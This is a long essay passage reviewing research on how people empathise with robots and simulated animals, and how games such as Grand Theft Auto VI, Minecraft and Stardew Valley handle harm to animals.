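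Rosenthal-von der Pütten's group also scanned the brains of 14 people watching videos in which someone treated a human dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box either affectionately or violently. When the treatment was affectionate, the researchers found no difference in the viewers' brain activity between the human and the robot, though with only 14 people this is weak evidence that there was none. When it was violent, they did find a difference. The viewers were distressed by the violence towards the robot, but they reported more distress for the human.

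How much people mind seeing a robot mistreated depends on the kind of robot. *Facing Social Robots*, a German-language work that builds on the same line of research, reports that people felt the most pity, empathy and sadness for the mistreated dinosaur Pleo, less for Reeti, a robot with human-like features, and the least for Roomba, the vacuum cleaner. In general, robots that expressed emotion drew stronger reactions than robots that did not. None of the three has an inner life that would justify the ranking, but Pleo's crying gives people more to respond to than Roomba's movements do.

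Responses vary with the person as well as the robot. Rosenthal-von der Pütten said in IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* that some participants in her group's earlier work with an assistive robot seemed to bond with it over time, while others treated it as a piece of technology. Averaging across both kinds of people can make it look as though everyone felt moderate sympathy, when some felt a great deal and others almost none.

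### Robot insects and a mallet

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a robotic toy themselves instead of watching a video. They recruited 101 people aged 18 to 57 through university mailing lists and told them only that the study was about people and robots. Each participant watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, in an enclosure on a table. The experimenter then put the toy on a board where a hidden magnet held it, brought out a mallet, put it in the participant's hand and told them to strike the toy.

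The main measure was hesitation, the number of seconds between the end of the instruction and the blow. If people feel for the toy, they should take longer to hit it.

Researchers randomly assigned the participants to six groups. Half of the groups watched the toy move, and the other half watched it lie still. Some people read nothing before being told to strike it. Others read a short description of "Frank", who was friendly and easily distracted, liked to play, and had been excited since meeting some other bugs the week before. The rest read about an unnamed object that had lived around the lab for a few months, had recently got out of the building, and had behaved oddly ever since.

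People who read nothing hesitated for 3.53 seconds on average. Those who had read about Frank took 5.44 seconds, and those who had read about the object's adventures took 6.06. Movement made no overall difference, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to be slower to hit a toy that had been scuttling about. Almost all of the effect of the stories came from the groups whose toy lay still:

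| Average hesitation | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Toy lay still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Toy moved | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

The evidence for these differences varies in strength. For each story taken on its own, the chance of seeing so large a difference if stories had no effect was a little under 5 per cent. But Darling and colleagues used a test that counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. Counting both directions would raise the figure to about 9 per cent, which is too high for most psychologists to accept the difference as a finding. The evidence from the comparison among the toys that lay still is much stronger, with a chance below 0.4 per cent, and the result remains significant after correcting for the four comparisons made.

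The researchers offer two possible explanations for why movement weakened the effect. The scuttling may have made participants who disliked insects more willing to hit the toy, while making others more reluctant. Or the stories may have led people to expect a livelier creature than the one they saw. Frank was supposed to run around and play, but a Hexbug only buzzes along in a very simple way. If the second explanation is right, a designer who gives a simulated dog a touching biography may lose the benefit when players notice how simply it behaves.

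The researchers also gave everyone a questionnaire on three kinds of empathy, to check whether people hesitated out of empathy or because the toy looked valuable. Those in the upper half for empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 seconds for those in the lower half. Scores for the other two kinds, being easily distressed by others' troubles and identifying with fictional characters, made no clear difference. Among people whose toy lay still, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation when the toy had a story (0.37) but not when it had none (−0.12). One participant said he sympathised with Frank because he too had been at the lab for only a few months.

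That makes compassion a better explanation than the price of the toy, but participants answered the questionnaire after they were asked to hit the toy with a mallet. The researchers assumed that the order did not matter because the questions concern lasting traits. But someone who has just balked at hitting Frank might well describe herself as soft-hearted because of it. Giving people the questionnaire a week earlier would have removed this doubt.

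The average hesitation times also include people who refused to hit the toy. The researchers recorded each refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation. This did not distort the statistical tests, which used only the order of the times, but it means the averages barely distinguish people who refused from people who hesitated for a long time and then hit the toy.

Everyone in the study faced the same kind of toy, but a few sentences on a sheet of paper changed how long people hesitated. Because those sentences did not change what the toy could feel, hesitation is a poor guide to sentience. It is more useful for learning how designers can protect a creature, since a name and a short history acted as mild design friction. That friction added only a few seconds, though, and will not stop a player who wants the loot.

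Darling has also asked whether mistreating a social robot could be an early sign of an abusive personality. The link between hesitation and compassion offers only slight support for this, because a participant who brings the mallet down promptly has done what an experimenter asked him to do to a cheap toy, which is far from abuse. No one checked whether the participants behaved differently towards animals or people afterwards. The link reflects how compassionate the participants already were, and does not suggest that hitting toys made them less so.

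### Creatures on a screen

A game dog has no physical body, which may weaken people's sympathy for it. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues tested whether having a body matters in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* (2015), using a 57-centimetre humanoid robot called NAO. Each participant sat with the robot and solved a Sudoku puzzle while it made small talk about the weather or the participant's job. Participants believed the robot acted on its own, but a hidden operator controlled it.

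After about five minutes the robot began to twitch, stutter and repeat itself. Eventually it said that it had a computer virus, that it was afraid of losing its memory if anyone repaired it, and that it did not want the researcher to find out. The researcher then came in, looking bored, and pressed a button on the back of its head. Ten seconds later the robot introduced itself in a different voice and asked the participant's name.

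Twelve people went through this with the real robot and 14 with an animated copy that made the same movements on a computer screen. Another 13 saw the animated copy on a screen that showed it standing on the real table in front of them. Everyone then rated 24 feelings, such as "troubled" and "sympathetic", from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 24 to 120. The average was 66 for the real robot, 55 for the copy on the computer screen and 56 for the copy shown on the table.

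In a separate comparison, 12 people who played Sudoku with a real robot that never fell ill also averaged 55. Seo and colleagues cautiously suggest that people may feel no extra empathy when something bad happens to a simulated robot. If the same were true of simulated animals, the worry about game dogs would be hard to understand.

There are good reasons not to draw that conclusion. Several of the 24 feelings, including "warm", "tender" and "kind", could come from spending a pleasant 15 minutes with a friendly robot, so a score of 55 is not clear evidence of pity. The simulated robots also took up less of the participants' view than the real one and made no gear noise. The average, spread and margin of error for the 12 people who saw the real robot lose its memory are identical in both comparisons. These were probably the same 12 people, in which case both findings depend on how one small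 group felt.

Darling and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people empathize more with a virtual robot than with a physical one, but the results from its 39 participants suggest the opposite.

People also react to harm done to characters on a screen. Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a virtual character receiving the electric shocks, and Darling and colleagues report that people responded as if they were shocking a real person. The Norns existed only as pictures on a monitor, yet players felt strongly enough about them to threaten AntiNorn. A player who has raised a creature from an egg has a history with it that nobody can develop with an animated NAO over one puzzle.

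Hartmann, a media psychologist, reports that most gamers in one set of interviews said they did not feel bad about violence in games because they knew it was not really happening. He contrasts this with research on virtual reality and artificial characters, which suggests that the explanation is too simple. The gamers and the research could both be right, since a person can know that a dog is only code and still wince when it whimpers, much as people who know they are safe flinch at a film. Chittaro and Sioni measured the bodily responses of people hitting cartoon insects to look for reactions of this kind, which would not show up in an interview.

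Furlan, Medvet and colleagues came closer to a player's situation by leaving people free to be kind or cruel. Their 2022 paper, *On the Mutual Influence of Human and Artificial Life*, describes a small artificial world in which ten worm-like creatures swim about looking for food. Each worm has a simple neural network with 40 inputs, including nearby food, its own energy and whether a webcam can see a human face, and three outputs (ahead, left and right). A worm that runs out of energy dies, and a new one takes its place, usually a slightly altered copy of a survivor. The longer a worm has lived, the more likely it is to be copied.

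The team had 36 unpaid volunteers, 24 men and 12 women, each interact with this world for five minutes. They could click to place food near a worm or to kill one, or they could do nothing. Every volunteer started from the same saved world, so they all began with equally lively worms. Before playing, they said whether they thought artificial creatures could suffer and how they meant to behave. Afterwards they described how they had behaved and, if they had killed any worms, why.

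None of the volunteers planned to behave badly. Good actions made up more than 70 per cent of what each volunteer did, and the share tended to be higher among those who thought the worms could suffer. Volunteers who admitted to behaving fairly negatively had lower shares of good actions, so people seem to have judged their own behaviour reasonably well.

These figures may slightly overstate how kind the volunteers were, because the share counts one piece of food as equal to one death. Someone who scattered 90 pieces of food and killed ten worms would score 90 per cent, despite having killed as many worms as the world holds at one time. The differences between groups are visible in the charts, but the researchers did not test whether they could be due to chance. Immediately before playing, people also had to say whether the worms could suffer, so some may have tried to act consistently with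 their answer.

Oddly, volunteers who behaved better were more likely to say that they had hurt the worms. The researchers conclude that some people are so disconnected from artificial life that they see it as a mere object. A less gloomy explanation is that people who believe the worms cannot suffer will say they did not hurt them, however many they kill, while people who believe the worms can suffer will say they did after even one careless click.

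The volunteers killed mostly out of curiosity, by accident, or to get rid of worms with features they disliked. Furlan and colleagues found this last reason disturbing. It would certainly be disturbing in someone looking after real animals, but for someone who thinks he is looking at coloured shapes, it may be closer to weeding a flower bed. The worms also do not cry out, so these volunteers never had to ignore the kind of whimper that makes the behaviour of AntiNorn's followers seem cruel.

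The researchers also tested whether visitors affected the worms. They ran the world 90 times without real people. In 30 runs simulated visitors fed a few worms at regular intervals, in another 30 they killed a few, and in the remaining 30 nobody interfered. Over roughly 3,000 generations the worms became smaller and lived longer, with little difference between the three sets of runs. The researchers suggest there may have been too few interventions to have an effect. In the runs with interventions, a visitor came about 120 times and affected one to three worms each time, so killings were rare compared with deaths from hunger.

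### How an injury suggests a mind

*People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which people credited a robot or a dead body with more of a mind when they saw it as the target of harm. People seem to reason backwards from the act to its target. Cruelty normally has a victim who can feel, so an act that looks cruel makes its target seem able to feel.

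Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, tested whether seeing an injury, with no account of its cause, is enough to make people attribute more mental capacity to a face. They showed people pictures of robotic and human-like faces, some with a wound, and asked how capable each was of feeling, and of planning and acting. The wound raised the ratings for both kinds of face. The study used still pictures of faces, but it seems fair to extrapolate that a limp or a bleeding flank would have the same effect for a simulated dog.

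Harm to a simulated animal may itself change players' impressions of whether it can feel, which weakens those impressions as evidence. If a studio adds a bleeding wound to a game dog and more players then say that the dog can feel pain, the studio has changed only a texture file. In the earlier research, harm made people more willing to credit even a corpse with a mind, though a corpse cannot feel anything. So when players become convinced that a simulated animal suffers after watching someone torture it, as many of the Norns' defenders did, the torture may have produced part of the conviction.

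The same tendency could protect simulated animals. *Improving Evaluations of Robots* summarises earlier work in which showing people a robot in a harmful situation made them empathise with it and judge it more favourably. It also notes that people often find a machine eerie when it seems to have thoughts and feelings. A wounded creature might therefore seem both more sympathetic and more unsettling. The unease is probably much weaker for a dog in a game than for a talking machine, because players expect a dog to have feelings.

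Much of this evidence comes from people who looked at pictures and clips. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, point out that online videos shape what people believe about robots, and that abuse may strengthen the tendency to treat robots as though they were human. A player who kicks a dog in a game knows why he did it and that the dog will be back in a minute, while a stranger watching a clip sees only the kick and hears the yelp. Viewers may well be more convinced of the dog's pain than the player was.

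### Children and the robot dog AIBO

Children are more likely than adults to be unsure what a robot is. In a 2009 study, the developmental psychologist Gail Melson and colleagues let 72 children aged 7 to 15 play with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, and with a friendly live dog, and then questioned them. More children attributed mental states and moral standing to the live dog than to AIBO, and they spent more time touching the live dog and staying close to it. But most also talked about AIBO and behaved towards it in ways that suited a real dog.

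A child who says in an interview that it would be wrong to hit the robot dog AIBO may think that the robot would feel pain, that it would break, or that the researcher would be cross. Only the first reason treats the robot as a creature with interests of its own.

In 2006 Peter Kahn, Melson and others gave 80 preschool children both AIBO and a stuffed toy dog. The children were warier of AIBO and tried more often to get it to respond. They mistreated the stuffed dog more, but they also did more to bring it to life in their play. A child who throws a stuffed dog across the room may be pretending that it can fly. Similarly, a child who hurts a simulated puppy is not necessarily being cruel.

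### Surveys of moral concern

Experiments with a few dozen volunteers cannot show what the public thinks. Harris and Anthis reviewed the academic literature in 2021 and found little data on this, mostly from a few psychological studies of attitudes to robots and other artificial beings.

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs a survey on AI, morality and sentience, known as AIMS. It questioned 3,500 American adults across the 2021 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 about one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it. The last two views are compatible, since a person may want nobody to make sentient AI because they think it would deserve protection.

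People answering the question about rights are told to suppose that the AI is sentient, so their answers don't show whether they think game animals can suffer, which is what players most disagree about. Someone who would give rights to any machine that can suffer may be certain that a game dog cannot. People can also act differently from how they answer a survey. Many of those who hesitated to hit Frank would probably have said beforehand that a Hexbug has no feelings, and some who support rights for sentient machines would have hit it without hesitating.

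## Grand Theft Auto VI and other games that show an animal's pain

Rockstar Games released Grand Theft Auto VI, a crime game, on 19 November 2026. Players control two criminals, Jason and Lucia, in Leonida, a fictional state resembling Florida and full of pets and wildlife. Around the time it came out, people began arguing over a clip in which a player kicks a dog. Much of the argument repeats the one about the Norns, but far fewer people now claim that the animal can suffer. The dispute is mainly about what sort of person would kick the dog, what watching it might teach others, and whether Rockstar should have allowed it.

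### What the dogs do

The game gives players several ways to be kind to a dog. GamesRadar+'s *How do you pet animals in GTA 6?* explains that a player who walks up to a dog or cat can praise or scold it, and that an option to pet it usually appears after some praise. According to VICE's *6 Wild Animal Encounters in GTA 6*, petting a dog refills some of the player's Focus, which slows time so that the player can aim better when shooting people. Players can also throw balls for dogs, and a clip in Shepard's *Please Enjoy These GTA 6 Clips Of Jason Petting, Fighting* (2026) shows a dog in goggles riding a jet ski with Jason.

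The clip, from a live broadcast, shows a player's character kicking a dog, which limps and whimpers. The police soon arrive and chase him. Mondo, a Bosnian news site, attributes the clip to Lacy, an American streamer with more than 3.5 million Twitch followers. The accounts that first shared it said the kick was an accident, but some viewers did not believe this.

Dogs also react when a player kills the person walking them. Krajewski (2026) reports in *GTA 6 wywołuje wyrzuty sumienia. Gracze odkryli jeden z najbardziej przygnębiających detali* that clips of this appeared on X on 28 November. The dog goes up to the body, whimpers, lowers its ears and tucks in its tail. It sniffs the body and then lies down beside it, as though waiting for the person to wake up. If the player comes too close, the dog may attack. 24tv.ua's *Гравці розчулені поведінкою собак у GTA 6*, which cites the games site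 IGN, adds that reviewers tested this and got the same result.

PlayGround.ru's *Игроков GTA 6 мучает совесть из-за слишком реалистичной реакции собак* credits the dogs' behaviour to a new depth of artificial intelligence and calls their emotions frighteningly believable. But a programmer could produce everything in these descriptions by checking whether the owner is down and, if so, whether the player is near the body. The second check would determine whether the dog attacks or mourns. The dogs' software may do more than that, but nobody has reported any sign that a dog learns from a kick, as a Norn learns from a slap. On present evidence the limp and the mourning are scripted reactions, so there is no good direct reason to object to the kick.

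Some of the other footage may not come from the game. IBTimes UK's *GTA 6 Clips of Women Being Beaten and Shot Draw Disgust* examines two clips that people shared as scenes from Grand Theft Auto VI. In one, a man strikes a woman on a beach and a dog knocks him down. In the other, a man shoots a woman lying beside a road. Neither recording shows which game was running, and either could come from another title or a modified version. People cited the clips as evidence of what Rockstar allows, although nobody had verified them.

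### Whether a kick brings the police, and whether pets can die

Mondo treats the police chase as the game's response to the kick, but the clip shows only that the chase came after it. The player might already have been wanted for something else, or a passer-by might have reported him. IBTimes UK's *GTA 6 Update* (2026), which describes a pre-release demonstration, says that a witness's reaction does not automatically start a chase, and that what people see and what officers learn later seem to matter.

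A player with no crimes on record could settle this by kicking a dog in an empty place, then another in front of a witness, and repeating both several times. If the police came only when there was a witness, the game would be treating the kick as a crime that someone has to report. If they also came to the empty place, the kick alone would be triggering the police response.

Pets can die in *Grand Theft Auto VI*. *No! Pablo Julio!*, from Rands in Repose, describes running over a French bulldog while stealing a car, just after calming it with treats and praise. Jason and Lucia each have a Criminal Profile, a score that takes such deaths into account. It has five levels: Professional, Hardened, Violent, Psycho and Irredeemable. VGC's *GTA 6* lists regularly killing domesticated animals, alongside killing civilians and police, as a way of becoming a Psycho.

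The consequences grow as the profile gets worse. A Psycho cannot surrender, and the police are much more likely to shoot on sight, according to IBTimes Australia's *GTA 6 Criminal Profile Explained*. A character who stays a Psycho for too long becomes permanently Irredeemable, which stops Focus from refilling by itself and, according to Rockstar, affects the end of the story.

This penalty does little to protect any one dog. The profile stays off the screen during normal play, though the game gives some immediate feedback. When Valentine ran somebody over with a boat, a small signal showed that she was adding to a "psycho" profile (*It's Hard To Be A Pacifist In GTA 6*, 2026). The score also combines harm to dogs with harm to people. A player who has shot thirty police officers may already be rated Psycho before encountering a dog, and once he is rated Irredeemable, killing another dog cannot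 lower his profile any further.

It is also unclear whether the kick in the clip would count, since the guides mention killing pets but are not clear about hurting them. They agree that hunting does not count. According to Red Bull's *GTA 6 Criminal Profile*, players lose standing for killing pets "or other helpless animals", but not for stalking deer. A deer with a rifle pointed at it is about as helpless as a dog, so the rule seems to follow what society accepts rather than whether the animal can defend itself, a pattern that worries Coghlan and Sparrow.

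Some players do not experience the profile as a deterrent. GamesRadar+'s *I learned to love GTA 6's Criminal Profile system* says the system helps shape the player's story and is not a punishment. A player who wants to tell the story of a monster would want the "Psycho" result.

### The objection to the kick, and the reply

Luísa Mell, a Brazilian animal-rights activist, commented on Instagram that the scene of violence against a dog was horrible and of course encouraged abuse. She asked whether there was anything she could do and said she knew nothing about these games. Veja's *Luísa Mell se manifesta após cena de violência contra cachorro em jogo* quotes her in full, along with a supporter who linked the scene to what he said was a rise in animal cruelty on live broadcasts. According to Mondo, as the clip spread through TikTok, X and Instagram, other users wrote that the act should not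 be in the game, and some feared it might make such violence seem normal to younger players.

Mell offered no evidence for her causal claim, and no study appears to have tested it. Her unfamiliarity with games does not make her wrong, but it matters because she saw only a few seconds of a broadcast, without the petting, the penalties or the rest of the game. The supporter's point about broadcasts is more specific and easier to defend. If viewers reward a streamer with attention for kicking a simulated dog, he has a reason to do it again, whatever he feels about dogs.

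The usual reply was that people are shot throughout the game. Commenters quoted by Mondo pointed out that players run over, rob and blow up pedestrians, and asked why hurting a dog should be unacceptable. Coghlan and Sparrow answer that the norms protecting animals are weaker than those protecting people, but this is less convincing for dogs than for deer or pigs.

A better answer is that many players object to harming anyone innocent, and a dog is an obvious example. Valentine accidentally hit an old woman with a pistol during an in-game robbery and shouted an apology at her television. She was upset because the woman had done everything the robbers told her to. She felt much less troubled about shooting gangsters who had tried to kill her first, and species can't explain the difference because they were human too.

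The critics quoted in IBTimes UK's report on the unverified clips objected to the beating of women as well as the killing of dogs. The reply that the game also lets players kill people doesn't answer these critics, because it would give them another reason to dislike the game.

### Players who felt guilty

Players responded differently to the mourning dogs, because in these scenes the player has hurt a person and the dog shows grief. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reports that some players said they would stop attacking people out with their pets. One joked that Rockstar had "added guilt" to the game's characters.

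If those players kept their word, the dog's grief protected its owner, but a player looking for a victim could still choose a pedestrian without a dog. Not everyone who felt bad meant to change. One viewer said he was telling himself that the owner had only been knocked out, which eases the guilt without sparing anyone. Another player kept a dog busy with fetch so that it would not warn its owner, and then killed her. He said she had mistreated the dog, and he was surprised that it grieved for her anyway.

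The writer who ran over the French bulldog dealt with his guilt by reloading an earlier point in the game, when the dog was still alive. Reloading takes some time, so he imposed a small inconvenience on himself. Players can also easily escape any penalty the game attaches to a death by reloading.

These reports are weak evidence that the dogs changed how people play. They record what a few people said online, and those who felt nothing had less reason to post. Several of PlayGround.ru's readers were unmoved. One wrote that players stab people who scream and beg, but everyone cries as soon as a dog whimpers. Another joked that it would be merciful to finish off the grieving dogs as well. The game may also make some players gentler for reasons unrelated to dogs. Barker (2026) writes in *GTA 6 Made Me Want to Be a Good Guy (or Girl)* that he found himself obeying the traffic rules.

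None of these reports quotes Rockstar on why its dogs limp or mourn. The closest evidence is from before the release, when Rob Nelson, who helps run Rockstar's Edinburgh studio, played the game for the magazine Edge. A police Alsatian pinned Jason to the ground, and the people watching urged Nelson not to shoot it. They sided with a dog that was attacking the hero and had not yet been hurt, but their reaction does not show what Rockstar wanted players to feel.

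### PETA's protest in Miami

Before the game's release, *Rockstar Games Confirms Change to GTA 6 Police* predicted that the killing of police dogs would outrage PETA, the American animal-rights organisation. PETA, which has often used popular games in its campaigns, did respond to the game, but not with outrage.

Grand Theft Auto VI features a parody animal activist group called Dodos Rising. Players help its members free an orca from a marine park and a chimpanzee from a laboratory, with poor results. *PETA Has Rebranded Because of GTA 6* (Carter, 2026) reports that the orca dies in the activists' care and that its owners were going to release it anyway. iDNES.cz's *GTA 6 plní i stránky bulváru. Pobavte se nejbizarnějšími příběhy* describes another scene, in which an activist opens a bear's cage and the bear tears her apart.

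PETA took the parody's name for its account on X. On 1 December its members protested in the Wynwood district of Miami, outside a burger restaurant that had temporarily become Burger Shot, a chain from the games. PlayGround.ru reports that one wore a chimpanzee costume and another was made up as an orca. They carried a model of a cow's head and signs saying that real cows do not respawn, the gaming term for coming back after death. *『GTA6』ゲーム内の動物愛護団体が現実のマイアミ「Burger Shot」前に出現* (ずんこ。, 2026) gives the date as 2 December, probably because it was already the next day in Japan.

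PETA jokingly announced online that it was closing the Vice City branch of Dodos Rising, saying that activists who get eaten by orcas are bad for fundraising. It also published a guide to playing the game kindly, with advice on watching birds and finding animals to pet.

PETA was using the game to draw attention to real cows. The joke on the signs depends on the difference between them and the animals in the game, which come back when the player reloads. In the statements these outlets quote, PETA did not ask Rockstar to remove the kick. In its guide, PETA asks players to behave differently but does not call for changes to the game, which is close to what Coghlan and Sparrow recommend.

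### Honour and named dogs in two earlier games

Rockstar had already built a score of this kind into *Red Dead Redemption 2*, its 2018 western. The player's honour rises with decent acts and falls with cruel ones. Hunters with bloodhounds track players who have a large enough bounty, and killing the bloodhounds lowers the player's honour, according to Beebom's *GTA 6's Police Will Have K9 Units to Assist Them During Pursuits* (2026).

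A player who wounds a deer and leaves it to suffer loses honour. Hunting is allowed, and the player can avoid the loss by finishing the deer off quickly. The player can hear from the deer's cries that it still needs to be killed, and the honour penalty gives him a reason to do it.

The Criminal Profile, at least as the guides describe it, counts dead pets, so a player who leaves a dog limping may lose nothing. The rule about wounded animals is instead based on suffering, so it can make a second shot the decent thing to do. This resembles what many real hunters believe they owe an animal, though it does little for anyone who wants the deer to live. Since no deer in the game suffers, the rule makes sense only as a lesson for the player or as part of the character he is playing.

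Naughty Dog's *The Last of Us Part II* (2020) marks a dog's death with grief instead of a score. Its heroine, Ellie, has to get past armed patrols with guard dogs that follow her scent. If she kills a dog, its handler cries out its name. The game's director, Neil Druckmann, described it as a story about cycles of violence. The handlers' grief fits that theme because it presents Ellie's enemies as people who have lost somebody.

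In the mallet experiment, people who had read about Frank beforehand hesitated longer before hitting him. A player controlling Ellie learns a dog's name only from the cry after its death. That is too late to protect the dog, though it may make the player more reluctant to kill the next one.

The guard dogs also put the player in a harder position than the dog in Lacy's clip did. They can find Ellie and give her away, so the player may lose the fight by sparing them. A player who kills one may feel terrible about it and still think it was the sensible choice. At one point, the player cannot continue until Ellie has killed a dog called Alice. Later the player controls Abby, one of Ellie's enemies, and gets to know Alice as a friendly companion. Alice's death may well make players feel guilty, but it is not design friction, because they cannot avoid it.

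### Whether a visible reaction deters harm or rewards it

A whimper can discourage a player from kicking an animal again if he hears it, takes it as a sign of pain, feels bad, and connects that feeling with the kick. Any of these steps can fail, since he may be paying attention to something else, find the sound funny, or feel bad but blame the game. The whimper also comes too late to prevent the first kick, unless he has already seen the reaction in someone else's clip.

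The same whimper can encourage a player who wants to see what the game will do. Games teach people to repeat actions that produce a response, and players would soon get bored of kicking a dog that didn't react. Curiosity was one of the main reasons volunteers gave for killing the worms in the experiment by Furlan and colleagues. In Grand Theft Auto VI, hurting an animal may also start a police chase, which is something many people buy the game for. The limp, whimper and chase also give streamers a clip that people will share.

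Both effects could occur at once in different players, and an average would hide them. Suppose 100 players meet a dog that does not react, and each kicks it twice, for a total of 200 kicks. Another 100 meet a dog that whimpers. Ninety of them stop after one kick, but ten enjoy the reaction and kick the dog 15 times each, for a total of 240 kicks. The total is higher with the whimper, even though it stopped most players from kicking the dog again.

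The reason for protecting the dog determines which figure matters. Someone who worries about players growing callous should probably be pleased about the ninety and concerned about the ten. If the dog could feel, the total would matter most, and the whimper would have made things worse.

We cannot count the players in each group from clips and comments, because people share whatever is most striking. A studio could find out by randomly giving players different versions of the same dog and recording what each player does next.

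| What the studio records | If the whimper deters the player | If the player wants the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A second kick, compared with a silent dog | Less likely | More likely |
| What he does straight after the kick | Leaves, pets the dog or reloads | Stays to watch or saves a clip |
| Kicks once he knows the reaction well | Remain rare | Fall off if he was curious, continue if he enjoys it |
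| Effect of a longer, more varied whimper | Fewer kicks | More kicks |

A third group of players should meet a dog that reacts as noticeably as the whimpering one without seeming hurt, for example by barking and trotting away. Comparing the whimpering dog only with a silent one would be unfair, because any response is more interesting than none. If players kick the barking dog as often as the whimpering one, they want a response of some kind, but if they kick the whimpering dog more, the signs of pain are part of the attraction.

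The studio would also have to switch off the police and the Criminal Profile in all three versions. Otherwise it could not tell whether players were avoiding the whimper or the penalty. It should separate accidental first kicks from deliberate ones, and compare people who are broadcasting with people playing alone. Even then, the results would show only how players treat the simulated dog.

If the data showed that a small group of players kept kicking the dog to get a reaction, the designers could keep the whimper but make the dog run away after the first kick and stay out of reach for the rest of the day. A player who kicked it by accident would still hear that he had hurt it, although he would have to find another dog to hear the whimper again.

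## Minecraft, Stardew Valley and Dwarf Fortress: games that limit harm to animals

Designers can also act before any harm occurs, by leaving a harmful act out of the game or making it unprofitable. Minecraft, Stardew Valley and Dwarf Fortress are each known for a decision that limits harm to animals, though in Minecraft the animals at risk were real.

### Parrots and cookies in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a block-building game by the Swedish studio Mojang, players can farm, tame or kill animals. In spring 2017 Mojang was preparing version 1.12, the first full release with parrots. The birds had already appeared in test versions, according to Neowin's *Minecraft takes away cookies from parrots following an outcry on Reddit*. Players tamed and bred them by feeding them chocolate chip cookies.

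A Reddit user called 1jl asked Mojang to choose another food because chocolate can kill real parrots, and some of the millions of children who would play the game would have parrots at home. Motherboard, VICE's technology site, quoted 1jl's example of a six-year-old offering chocolate chips to his mother's 45-year-old macaw. The post quickly became the most upvoted ever on the Minecraft forum, with more than 37,000 votes.

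Jens Bergensten, Minecraft's lead creative designer, told Motherboard by email that Mojang would change the parrots' food before the release. He said the cookies had needed a purpose in the game and were a quiet reference to Nirvana's song "Polly". The team had not considered what the chocolate would mean for real parrots. If Minecraft influenced children's behaviour at all, he wrote, "we want it to be a positive one". The Next Web covered the planned change on 17 May in *Minecraft is getting a change to protect real parrots* (2017). OnMSFT later reported that a pre-release of version 1.12 had replaced the cookies with seeds.

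The change addressed the danger that a child would learn from the game that feeding a parrot cookies is kind, try it on a real bird and kill it. It did not benefit the parrots in the game. Under the old rule, a cookie won a parrot's trust and helped it breed, so someone who cared only about the simulated birds would have had no reason to object.

1jl's worry is easier to defend than Coghlan and Sparrow's fear of growing indifference, which is hard to detect. For the harm 1jl described to happen, a child need only pick up one false belief and act on it once. The risk may have been smaller than the post suggested, though. Marc Morrone, who co-owned a parrot shop on Long Island, told Motherboard that most parrots are clever enough to avoid bitter dark chocolate, the most dangerous kind, and that milk chocolate is not much of a risk. He still recommended changing the food, and suggested blueberries.

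Even a small risk to real parrots was enough to justify the change, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose ten million children play the game, one in a thousand lives with a parrot, and one in a thousand of those children offers it a cookie. Ten parrots would then be offered chocolate, and probably fewer would die. Mojang gave up only a joke and a use for cookies, so it did not need proof that any child would copy the game. The same evidence would have been a poor reason to remove parrots altogether.

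### Farming without slaughter in Stardew Valley

Eric Barone developed Stardew Valley, a game about running a small farm, on his own. Players grow crops, fish, explore mines and keep animals. They can collect eggs and milk from their farm animals but cannot butcher them for meat. Barone left butchering out because he wanted players to name their animals and look after each one individually, which fit the feeling he wanted the game to have.

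He also expected some players to use spreadsheets to find the most profitable way to farm, although he hoped that most would learn by playing. Butchering could have given the spreadsheet players a reason to kill every cow they owned. Suppose a grown cow earns 50 coins a day from milk and fetches 2,000 as meat, while a calf costs 1,200 and takes five days to start giving milk. Replacing the cow would bring in

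2,000 − 1,200 − (5 × 50) = 550 coins

so the best plan would be to slaughter each cow as soon as she was grown and buy another calf. There would be little point in naming her. Without butchering, the same player makes the most money by keeping the cow.

Barone could have used prices to discourage players from killing their animals. He had already done something similar with cooking, which he deliberately made unprofitable while giving meals bonuses that help with farming, fishing, mining and exploring. If a cow's meat had sold for 1,200 coins, the player would have lost 250 coins by replacing her, and anyone playing for profit would have left her alone. But with this kind of design friction, every player could still have killed an animal they had named. Barone wanted a particular mood, and leaving the act out probably suited it better.

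The main objection is that this sanitises farming. On real farms, producing milk and eggs usually involves killing. Many hatcheries kill male chicks because they will never lay, and dairy farms generally send cows to slaughter when their milk declines. Players of Stardew Valley get the milk and eggs without any of this. Van Ooijen made a similar criticism of the meat that grows on bushes in The Sims 3. The omission in Stardew Valley is less obvious than meat growing on bushes, because many people don't know what happens to dairy cows.

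The objection is partly right. A child could come away from Stardew Valley with a false belief about dairy farming, just as a child could have come away from Minecraft believing that parrots can safely eat cookies. But correcting the belief about dairy farming would require a much bigger change. Mojang replaced cookies with seeds and left the rest of Minecraft the same, whereas adding a slaughterhouse would make Stardew Valley a different game. The belief that dairy cows die of old age is also less dangerous, because it is unlikely to lead a child to harm a cow, while a child who fed a parrot cookies could have poisoned it.

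Barone's explanation concerns the game's mood, so it doesn't address the charge that the game misleads people. A better defence is that the game treats animals as individuals. Coghlan and Sparrow complain that games present animals as disposable, and a cow with a name and a daily routine is nearly the opposite. A player who has looked after one for fifty hours may be more troubled to learn about slaughter than someone who has never thought about cows. But she may also feel more comfortable buying milk, because she associates it with contented cows.

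Lauren Woolbright, who teaches game design at Flinders University in Australia, says one reason to include unpleasant acts in games is that players can feel guilt and responsibility in a way that television viewers cannot. She told the science magazine Cosmos that the whaling in *Assassin's Creed IV*, where players harpoon whales and sharks for materials and income, was one of the most disturbing things in the series. Unlike people watching a documentary about whaling, she said, players do it themselves and see the consequences of their actions.

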